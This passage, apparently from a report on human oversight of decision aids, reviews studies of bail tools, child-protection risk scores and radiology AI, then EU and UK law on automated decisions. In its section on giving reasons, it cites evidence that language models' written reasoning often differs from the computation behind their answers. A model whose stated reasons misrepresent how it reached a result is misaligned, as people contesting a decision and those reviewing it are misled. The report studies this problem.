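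In Utah, the raw rearrest rates give some support to the judges. Among the defendants the tool would have released, judges who had not seen its assessment released some and required cash bail from others. Within two years, 9.8% of those released were arrested for a new offence, compared with 14.0% of those required to post cash bail. The judges may have recognised a risk that the tool missed, but Imai and colleagues warn that such figures are not enough to determine who was right, since the bail decision itself may have affected what defendants did.

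Imai and colleagues also object to treating high risk as a reason for bail. Bail prevents a crime only if the defendant would offend without it but not with it. Some defendants would offend either way, and bail might even make others more likely to offend. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant without bail may therefore be making a sensible choice, even though it would count as under-reliance in a study that scores decisions by risk alone.

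### Child-protection staff and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see whether staff notice bad advice. After the county introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016, the fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into some calculations, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 referrals, each a report about one or more children. Scores run from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool marks the referral for a "mandatory" investigation, which staff can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

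Staff investigated 66% of all marked referrals but 57% of those that the tool should not have marked. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as the county opened a case in more than half of the investigated referrals whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

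The staff gave the tool some weight. They investigated 58% of the referrals that deserved a "mandatory" mark before its introduction and 71% afterwards.

The study's main limitation is that it only covers scores that were wrong because the model had received bad data, and staff could look up the correct data in another system. It therefore shows that people can catch errors in a model's inputs, but provides less evidence about cases in which the model receives the right data and still predicts badly, which are probably harder to spot. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked referrals, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

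Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that with the tool in use, investigators who had not seen the scores judged that more of the children they investigated needed further help. But children whose referrals staff closed without an investigation were reported again about as often as before. The county had become better at avoiding unnecessary investigations, but there was no sign that it was missing fewer children.

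### Racial disparities

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the tool would have made alone. The table shows the share of children selected for investigation under each set of decisions, in cases where the law left the choice open.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
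|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the tool's disparities. Based on the first row, staff may only have prevented the tool from widening an existing gap. The simulated tool also investigates more children of both races, which can enlarge a gap measured in percentage points. This does not explain the whole difference, because the tool alone would have investigated Black children at 1.36 times the rate of white children, compared with 1.16 times for staff using the tool.

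The analysis was a rerun with corrected data from the county, and the correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which is better. A county that had automated its decisions because of the first result would have based that choice on how the data were cleaned.

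*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the racial gap among children with similar scores to other features of their cases, including how the software fault affected them. It also found no evidence that experienced workers were better at making up for wrong scores.

### Field trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reported families in another US county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each morning and have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care. They looked up the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

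Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted teams to discuss things it left out, such as recent changes in a family with a long history of reports. The gains were concentrated in complex cases.

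Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing full automation, so they had to infer its results from the trial data. Their finding that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children is not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

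In Northampton County, child welfare supervisors received a risk score for a random subset of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that the scores led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk and changed little for others. Fewer children were reported again, and they found no evidence that racial gaps widened. However, a new report is a weaker measure of harm than a hospital admission, because removing a child from home may reduce reports whether or not it was the right decision.

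Risk scores can appear to have little effect on decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded meetings covering 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which had scores. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and did not account for context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two instances in which a high score changed a decision.

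Such caution is somewhat justified, because even a score of 20 meant a 35% chance that the child would leave home within two years. The recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and transcripts show only the influence that people express. If a team looked harder at a family because of a score, then explained its decision by what it found, the transcript would not show the score's influence. This may explain why Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries even though the teams did not follow the scores.

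### Radiologists combining two opinions

When an aid supplies a probability, the user has to combine it with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used past chest X-rays to test whether radiologists can do this. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes one part of the data, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases. They had the AI's probabilities for half of the cases and the patient's clinical history for half, so that some cases came with both, some with only one or the other, and some with neither.

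The AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists mistakenly gave the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooked that it was partly based on the same evidence as their own opinion. The experiment's main weakness is that no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

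An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 5% of patients like this one are ill, so the odds of illness are 1 to 19. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 19. The AI uses the same shadow and another small sign, which together quadruple the odds to 4 to 19, so it displays 17%. This figure is correct because it already includes everything the radiologist saw.

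A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds by 3 and then by 4, which gives 12 to 19, or 39%. If the radiologist also gives the AI half its proper weight, multiplying by 2 instead of 4, the odds are 6 to 19, or 24%. Here the second mistake partly cancels the first. With the costs from the earlier patient example, observation is the better choice at both 17% and 24%, but admission is better at 39%. A course that taught this radiologist only to trust the AI more would therefore make the decision worse.

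### Green's case against human oversight

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do this reliably. If so, requiring human oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe, and front-line staff take the blame when something goes wrong.

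Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Research from several US jurisdictions found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students used short profiles to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two kinds of advice were almost identical. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by seven percentage points. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the loss was not statistically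 significant for advice from the model. They were also less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones, whereas an overseer should be more likely to adjust it.

The child-welfare evidence contradicts Green's first claim, at least as a general rule. He acknowledges the Allegheny result but counters it with a study by Kiani and colleagues in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The trial by Grimon and Mills is harder to dismiss because it measured injuries to children, not just agreement with a corrected score. The Wisconsin trial is also evidence against his claim, because the judge made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone.

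The results may conflict because some overseers had more information and help than others. Sele and Chugunova's students had a short profile and no special knowledge, so they had little basis for spotting an error. Allegheny's staff had the caller's account and the original records, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial could also discuss each family with colleagues. People seem able to correct an algorithm when they have independent evidence and enough time to use it, but a policy that only requires a person to approve the result doesn't guarantee either.

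Green's second claim still holds, because success in one county can make oversight look adequate in places where nobody has tested it. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public would then review this evidence and decide whether to approve the algorithm. Trials like those in child protection provide this kind of evidence, but they take years, and an agency may replace its software before the results arrive.

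### Remedies and what they cost

An organisation has to know whether people rely on its decision aid too much or too little, because a remedy for over-reliance can make under-reliance worse. One common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the aid's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make them take longer.

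The study was small, and the researchers deliberately favoured images on which experts disagreed, so the effect may differ in routine cases. Still, answering first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This would help a hospital whose doctors accept almost all advice, but it would have been the wrong remedy in four of the seven clinical studies described earlier, where doctors already rejected too much good advice.

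Even a small delay can matter when staff are short. If answering before seeing the aid's suggestion adds one minute to a five-minute case, a doctor sees ten patients an hour instead of twelve. The extra minute is then worthwhile only if the errors it prevents among the ten would have done more harm than waiting does to the other two.

Showing the aid's uncertainty takes hardly any time, but the effects are inconsistent. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, cite one experiment in which people followed advice more readily when the system displayed high confidence, and another in which they followed it even when the system reported low confidence. A probability shows how sure the AI is, but not how much of its evidence the user has already considered. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw full probabilities and still gave them the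 wrong weight.

Explanations could help people use a decision aid if they showed which evidence the aid had used. The *2-Factor Retrieval* study gave clinicians supporting material along with the AI's answer, and they did slightly better than with the answer alone. Non-radiologists depended more on the AI, and its wrong answers misled them more easily. As Zhang's experiments also suggested, an explanation is most useful to people who know enough to check it, but reading it takes time that an expert may not need to spend.

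Allegheny's tool displayed a score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, since staff could have seen the false zeros. But with the facts neatly listed, staff might also have stopped opening the original records and so missed more errors.

The value of training depends on what it teaches. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that Allegheny's staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and so knew how to read the raw records. More experienced workers did not compensate better for wrong scores, so years of experience are no substitute for that training. The example above suggests teaching radiologists both how much weight to give the AI and which of their evidence it also uses. Such a course would take staff time, and its benefit is a guess because none of these studies tested one.

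There is better evidence that feedback helps people judge how far to trust an aid. In an experiment by Solans and colleagues, more than 400 people recruited online played a game about drilling for oil, with advice on where to drill. After each attempt, they immediately saw how much oil was there. Players relied on the advice roughly in proportion to its accuracy, and showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. But the game needed no expertise, little was at stake, and the results were immediate, whereas a social worker may wait two years to learn what happened to a child. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary people can learn how far to trust an aid when they see the results at once.

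An organisation can shorten the wait for feedback by mixing past cases with known outcomes into staff's work and telling them the outcome straight after each decision. This practice takes working time, but an aid may also save some. According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County tool slightly shortened team discussions in a separate trial, which could free some time for practice.

### Losing the skill to disagree

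All of these remedies assume that people can still do the job themselves. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. This is a danger with decision aids because doctors need the same skill to recognise an aid's errors as to work without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopy. They compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without the AI, before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. If the AI caused this difference, using it made doctors noticeably worse at finding adenomas without it within a few months.

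Critics replied that the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres' workload had risen sharply, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed from the earlier ones, because nobody assigned them at random. The result is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it is too weak to establish how large the loss is or whether it lasts.

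A hospital could test whether regular sessions without a decision aid help doctors maintain their unaided skill. It could randomly assign some doctors to these sessions, then compare how well both groups read the same past images without the aid. If the aid improves results, patients examined during these sessions would get worse results on average. Practicing on past cases would avoid this.

The staff in the Allegheny study caught wrong scores after years of making these decisions without any score. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the open question of whether workers who start after the tool's introduction will also catch them. These workers would have no earlier skill to lose, so a study that compares people before and after they receive an aid would not detect a failure to develop that skill.

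## Which parts of a decision an aid can take over

An agency can hand some of the tasks in a decision to software and keep the others. In Allegheny, the software predicted outcomes and the staff spotted exceptions, as when they caught a wrong score. The same decision also involves drawing up the options, weighing the possible outcomes, checking rules, giving reasons and committing the institution to a choice.

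The table shows roughly whether a system can do each task at all, whether it does it well enough, and whether it is allowed to do it.

| Task | Can a system do it? | What decides whether it does it well enough? | May it do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the options | Yes | How often it leaves out a good one | Yes, if people can add to the list |
| Predicting outcomes | Yes, given similar past cases | Its errors compared with those of staff | Usually |
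| Weighing outcomes | Yes, once it has weights | Little, because people disagree about the right answer | Only with weights from someone entitled to set them |
| Checking rules | Yes, if the terms are definite | Tests on cases with known answers | Usually |
| Spotting exceptions | Only those that leave a trace in its data | Tests with planted exceptions | Yes, as an extra check |
| Giving reasons | Yes | Whether they are the reasons that settled the case | Disputed for serious refusals |
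| Committing the institution | It can send the letter or the money | Whether it sends the right one | Only with legal authority |

Assessments of what an aid can do go out of date quickly. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, wrote that AI systems could not explain their reasoning the way people can, but language models now write explanations on request. Whether an aid is permitted to take over part of a decision is a separate question from whether it can do that part well. A bank clerk who copies the manager's signature onto a loan has acted without authority, even if the loan is sound, and an agency may have full authority to use a tool that predicts badly.

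### Values that the data do not supply

Records can show how often children come to harm at home, but not how many needless removals are worth accepting to prevent one such harm. Someone has to choose that number, and a developer may do so without noticing when deciding what the software should minimise.

Bellenguez and colleagues give the example of a dispatcher who plans delivery routes by hand. The dispatcher looks for short routes but rarely finds the shortest, which leaves drivers some slack. Software that minimises distance removes that slack, although nobody decided that drivers' rest had no value. They argue that developers have neither the training nor the mandate to settle such political questions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, also considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and observes that public law rarely pursues a single goal. Language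 models can now weigh several goals in writing, so developers' lack of a mandate is the more lasting objection.

People must choose how much weight to give each kind of error, but they don't have to choose again in every case. A legislature or agency can set the weights once and have software apply them to everyone. If case managers set their own weights, one might consider leaving a child in danger four times as bad as a needless removal, while another considers the two equally bad. The first will remove children whose risk is above 20%, and the second only those whose risk is above 50%, so whether a child with a 30% risk is removed depends on which of them handles the case.

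In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise". Their examples include two judges who pass different sentences for the same crime, and one judge who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. Marketplace's extract from the book, *When noise influences decision making* (2021), adds the example of case managers' decisions about foster care.

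In 2005 the Supreme Court gave US federal judges more discretion over sentences by ruling that sentencing guidelines no longer bound them. Huq cites research by Crystal Yang which found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive six months more. Yang also found that racial disparities grew. Huq adds that whether a difference between sentences is wrong depends on why we punish.

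Many judges reject uniform sentencing as a goal. In an interview with Issues in Science and Technology (2022), Kahneman attributed this partly to a tradition in which justice is whatever an experienced, ethical person decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. On that view, nobody without the same knowledge can call a sentence wrong, so there is no way to tell good judgement from noise.

Consistency is harmful when the weights are bad, because the software applies them to every family. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, sees great promise in algorithms for public agencies but accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination. Agreeing on the weights is also hard. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that the officials who will use a system disagree about principles, that a pilot group usually has to represent the rest, and that staff who join later have no say. Solove and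 Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to the idea that human decision-makers' flaws justify replacing them, because decisions about people raise special emotional and moral considerations.

The public can challenge a published weight but not one that a case manager applies privately. The need for value judgments is therefore a reason to keep a person involved mainly where policy doesn't cover the case or its goals conflict in a way that nobody foresaw.

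### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Experienced staff also know things that developers can't put into software beforehand. Bellenguez and colleagues compare this knowledge to Aristotle's practical wisdom. These staff have faced borderline cases and conflicts, tried different responses and seen what followed. They can describe only part of this to a developer, and some situations haven't happened yet when the developer asks.

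However, the discretion that lets staff use this knowledge can also add noise and bias to their decisions, and in many studies overrides have made predictions less accurate. Meehl's check applies here too, because an official who claims to see an exception may be wrong.

One compromise is for staff to supply a fact missing from the records and leave the conclusion to the software. Among the 100 patients with identical records, 20 could barely stand. If the doctor could record this by ticking a box, software that had learned the two groups' risks could recommend admitting those 20 and sending the other 80 home, at the same average cost of 3.2 that the doctor achieved. Any two doctors who ticked the box for the same patient would get the same recommendation.

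An aid can only use facts that somebody thought to put on the form. A social worker may notice that a child goes quiet whenever anyone mentions a particular uncle. A language model could read a note about it, but the social worker first has to realise that it matters.

The loss of skill that Bellenguez and colleagues fear could also make staff less likely to ask for changes to a tool, since people who see cases mainly through it may stop noticing what its categories leave out. For example, researchers have documented the isolation of lorry drivers, but most route-planning software gives dispatchers no direct way to reduce it. The paper acknowledges that giving discretion back to staff risks their using it for purposes the designers did not intend.

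Practical knowledge is a good reason to have people look for exceptions and suggest new options, but not to have them add up a claimant's income.

### A hearing, and reasons from someone who could decide otherwise

In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq takes the case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and uses it to examine the idea that people are entitled to a hearing. A hearing lets them supply facts that the agency lacks. Some philosophers also value the chance to take part for its own sake.

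People need to know the reasons for a decision to object to it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that someone may accept all the facts in a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. Publishing a system's goals and error rates helps people challenge the system as a whole, but not the decision it made about them. For an objection to have any effect, the person who hears it must also be able to change the result.

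Software can write reasons for a decision, but they may not be the ones that produced it. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation behind their answers. People can also give false accounts of their reasons, but a reviewer can question them, and they can change their minds.

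Having a person sign the decision does not solve this problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for generative AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A referee would review and sign each draft, which was supposed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed and revised the draft, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes may be enough for a referee who conducted the hearing and remembers it, but any other referee would barely have time to learn what happened there before signing the ruling.

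One could reply that the hearing can wait until someone appeals, since most people who get what they asked for have nothing to contest. Huq argues that a right to a human decision can only sensibly mean a right to human involvement after the machine has classified someone, because people already shape every system by choosing its data and goals.

Huq doubts that even appeals would help. Reviewers will reverse some correct refusals as well as wrong ones, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the strength of the case. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the wrongly refused claimants and 150 of the others appeal, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the correct ones, the appeals correct 16 errors and create 30. If 50 of the wrongly refused claimants appealed instead of 20, the appeals would correct 40 errors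 and still create 30. An agency can therefore make appeals more useful by helping people with good cases to appeal. Even the first set of appeals does more good than harm if refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one.

Huq also argues that many laws fix in advance which facts count, so anything else a claimant wants to add is irrelevant. This is true of new kinds of facts, but correcting false data is still relevant. Taylor only needed the agency to apply the existing rule to the right person. Huq prefers to improve the data and audit the system, which would help everyone and not just those who appeal. But an agency can do this and also hear appeals, which are one way for it to learn which data are wrong.

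Huq also points out that appearing before a hurried official who goes through one's failings can be humiliating, and some people might prefer a machine. An optional appeal leaves that choice to them. Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Even Kahneman and colleagues, who argue for reducing noise in judgments, accept that doing so raises serious concerns if it makes a fair hearing difficult or impossible (quoted by Heller in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*).

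### Discretion and the people who supply information

Much of the information in a file comes from people with a stake in the result. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) uses game theory to show that their reports can be more informative when a human might use discretion in the decision, even if humans decide no better than software.

In the model, an informant knows a fact and sends the agency a message about it. An algorithm handles a share χ of cases by a plan fixed in advance. In the other cases, a person works out what the message implies and takes the best action. Under full automation, all informants send whichever message the algorithm rewards most. If it rewards every message equally, they have no reason to make their messages informative, so in either case the agency can't count on learning anything.

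Suppose informants are "low" or "high" types, and all want the highest possible result on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who was certain of the type would give 0 to a low type and 1 to a high type. The algorithm handles half the cases and gives 0 to the message "low" and 1 to the message "high". Informants will use both messages only if both pay equally:

½ × 0 + ½ × (person's response to "low") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (person's response to "high")

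This requires the person to give 1 to "low" and 0 to "high", which makes sense only if high types say "low" and low types say "high". Every message is then false, but the person can still infer the type perfectly. So discretion makes informants informative but not honest in the ordinary sense.

In this example, the algorithm gives the wrong result in every case it handles because it has to offset the person's response. But the gap between its two responses only needs to be (1 − χ)/χ. When 99% of cases are automated (χ = 0.99), that gap is about 0.01, so the messages can stay informative even when people decide very few cases. Iakovlev concludes that full automation is never best for an agency that wants to protect itself against the worst case, though the agency can rely on learning the answer to only one yes-or-no question.

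The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Informants care only about the result and not about the truth.
- Messages cost nothing, so there are no penalties for lying.
- Everyone understands the arrangement, and the person draws the right inferences.
- Informants do not all send the same message. None of the arrangements in the model can prevent this, so Iakovlev rules it out by assumption, citing evidence that people tend to avoid it.

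When nearly all cases are automated, the algorithm must make both messages almost equally attractive to informants who always want a higher result. It can then treat the two messages very differently only by using a lottery, such as a guaranteed middling result for one message and a gamble between 0 and 1 for the other. A public agency would struggle to defend such a lottery. The "person" in the model is a decision-maker not bound by the plan, so software that was free to reinterpret messages could play the same part.

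A benefits agency can compare a claimant's stated income with payroll records and penalise false statements, so random checks would probably encourage honesty more than discretion would. Child protection relies more on reports that nobody can verify, but many of the people who make those reports care about the child as well as the result.

### A benefit renewal and a child removal

Suppose one agency has to renew the housing benefit of a tenant whose income and rent have not changed, and another is considering whether to remove a six-year-old from parents who deny neglect. The table gives suggestions for who should do each task.

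| Task | Routine benefit renewal | Contested child removal |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the options | The law already has | Officials, with suggestions from software and the family |
| Predicting outcomes | Hardly needed | Software can supply a risk score |
| Weighing outcomes | The legislature already has | An official, within published policy |
| Checking rules | Software | Software for deadlines, an official for terms such as "neglect" |
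| Spotting exceptions | Software flags mismatches and staff examine them | Staff who have met the family, with software as a second check |
| Giving reasons | Software for approvals, staff for refusals | The official who decided |
| Committing the institution | Software for approvals, staff for refusals | A person with legal authority |

Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software scores each claim and pays those above a threshold. Employees examine the rest without AI assistance and end up paying a sizeable share of them. Because the software only approves claims, every refusal comes from someone who can explain it. The same division would suit benefit renewals. If an agency had 10,000 renewals a month and software could approve 9,000, staff with 1,000 hours available could spend an hour on each remaining case instead of six minutes on every case.

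Buijsman prefers this to having staff check the software's answers, because people often check badly. In one experiment he cites, 181 recruiters judged job candidates less well with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. However, the insurer's employees know that the software did not approve the claims they receive, which may make them suspicious, and wrong payments go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample. In a benefits agency, a wrong refusal could leave a tenant unable to pay the rent, so the agency should keep paying until a person has decided.

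In the child's case, an appeal could not undo weeks of separation from the parents, so the hearing should come before the removal if the child can safely wait, and as soon as possible afterwards in an emergency. The hearing would still be needed even if predictions improved. A score far more accurate than the staff's own estimates would deserve more weight, but it would not show how to balance danger at home against the harm of separation, or reveal that a report in the file concerns another family.

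Officials need to make this decision consistently too. The agency can publish how they should weigh the two harms. It can also give several officials the same past file and compare their answers, which would show how much the decision depends on who makes it.

Software could also suggest what to find out before the hearing. Buijsman describes a sepsis aid that proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, without indicating whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors can then use the test results to explain their decision, without referring to the AI. A similar aid in child protection might suggest phoning the school or asking for an old hospital record.

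A hearing before the decision can also restore an option lost in an earlier task. If software summarises a long file and omits an aunt who could take the child in, the official will compare only home and foster care unless the parents mention her at the hearing.

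## Where the law draws the line between aided and automated decisions

A claimant's right to put their case to a person can depend on whether the law counts the decision as automated. Under EU data protection law, that depends on whether the decision rests solely on automated processing, while under the UK's it depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Other laws regulate the software itself or reserve certain decisions for a professional. A half-minute review by a person can therefore satisfy one law and fail another.

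### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

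In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU treated this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

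Regulators have long resisted reading "solely" in Article 22 to mean that an organisation can escape the article by having a person approve each result. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), European and UK guidance already advised that reviewers should check recommendations and not "routinely" apply them.

The SCHUFA judgment closed part of the gap in a different way. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers decided whether to lend.

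The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The calculation involved no person, and the score significantly affected the applicant because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when it was low. The Court also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

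The judgment sets no percentage for what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the referring German court's description of how lenders used the scores. It did not investigate whether bank staff reviewed applications carefully. On a literal reading, a bank that studies every file and still follows an excellent score 98% of the time also draws strongly on it. The test could cover some genuine decision aids as well as quasi-automation.

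It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. The Court was concerned about explanations because three parties were involved. A person can ask a benefits agency with its own software to explain both the score and the decision, so there is less need to treat the score as a separate decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). But the member states only agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

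### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

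Unlike the EU, the UK generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as health records, in an automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

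The Act does not define "meaningful". Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

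The person should do this for every decision, because spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The ICO gives the example of a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing records from an automated clocking-in system, which is a human decision even though software collected all the evidence.

These criteria resemble the conditions for a real choice described earlier, but they are not yet settled. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on September 30, 2026, according to the UK government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on whether human involvement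 counts as meaningful in certain kinds of case.

Fixed rules create another gap. Under the ICO's draft, a system does not make a "decision" when it applies a simple rule that a person set in advance. Its example is a business that has chosen which payment cards to accept. A hospital that admits every patient above a set risk score would still be covered, because calculating the score evaluates the patient. It is less clear whether software that stops a benefit when savings exceed a legal limit would be covered, although a mistake in the savings record could do just as much harm.

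The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never looked at it.

### The duty to inquire when a person does decide

Once a person is meaningfully involved, the UK safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. Public authorities must still inform themselves before deciding. This is called the Tameside duty, after a case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council there wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them quickly. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the education minister ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges,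 found that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed, because he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) argues that this duty also covers officials who rely on software. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. How much it must ask depends on the power it is using and how heavily it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly says that local councils may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the quality of its main inputs.

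The argument is persuasive because an official cannot know how much weight to give a fraud score without knowing how often such scores are wrong. But the duty is limited, because authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, since information about a system's reliability matters more when the authority relies more on the system.

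Even on Huq's view, a claimant must go to court and show that the missing information was important enough to make the decision irrational. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

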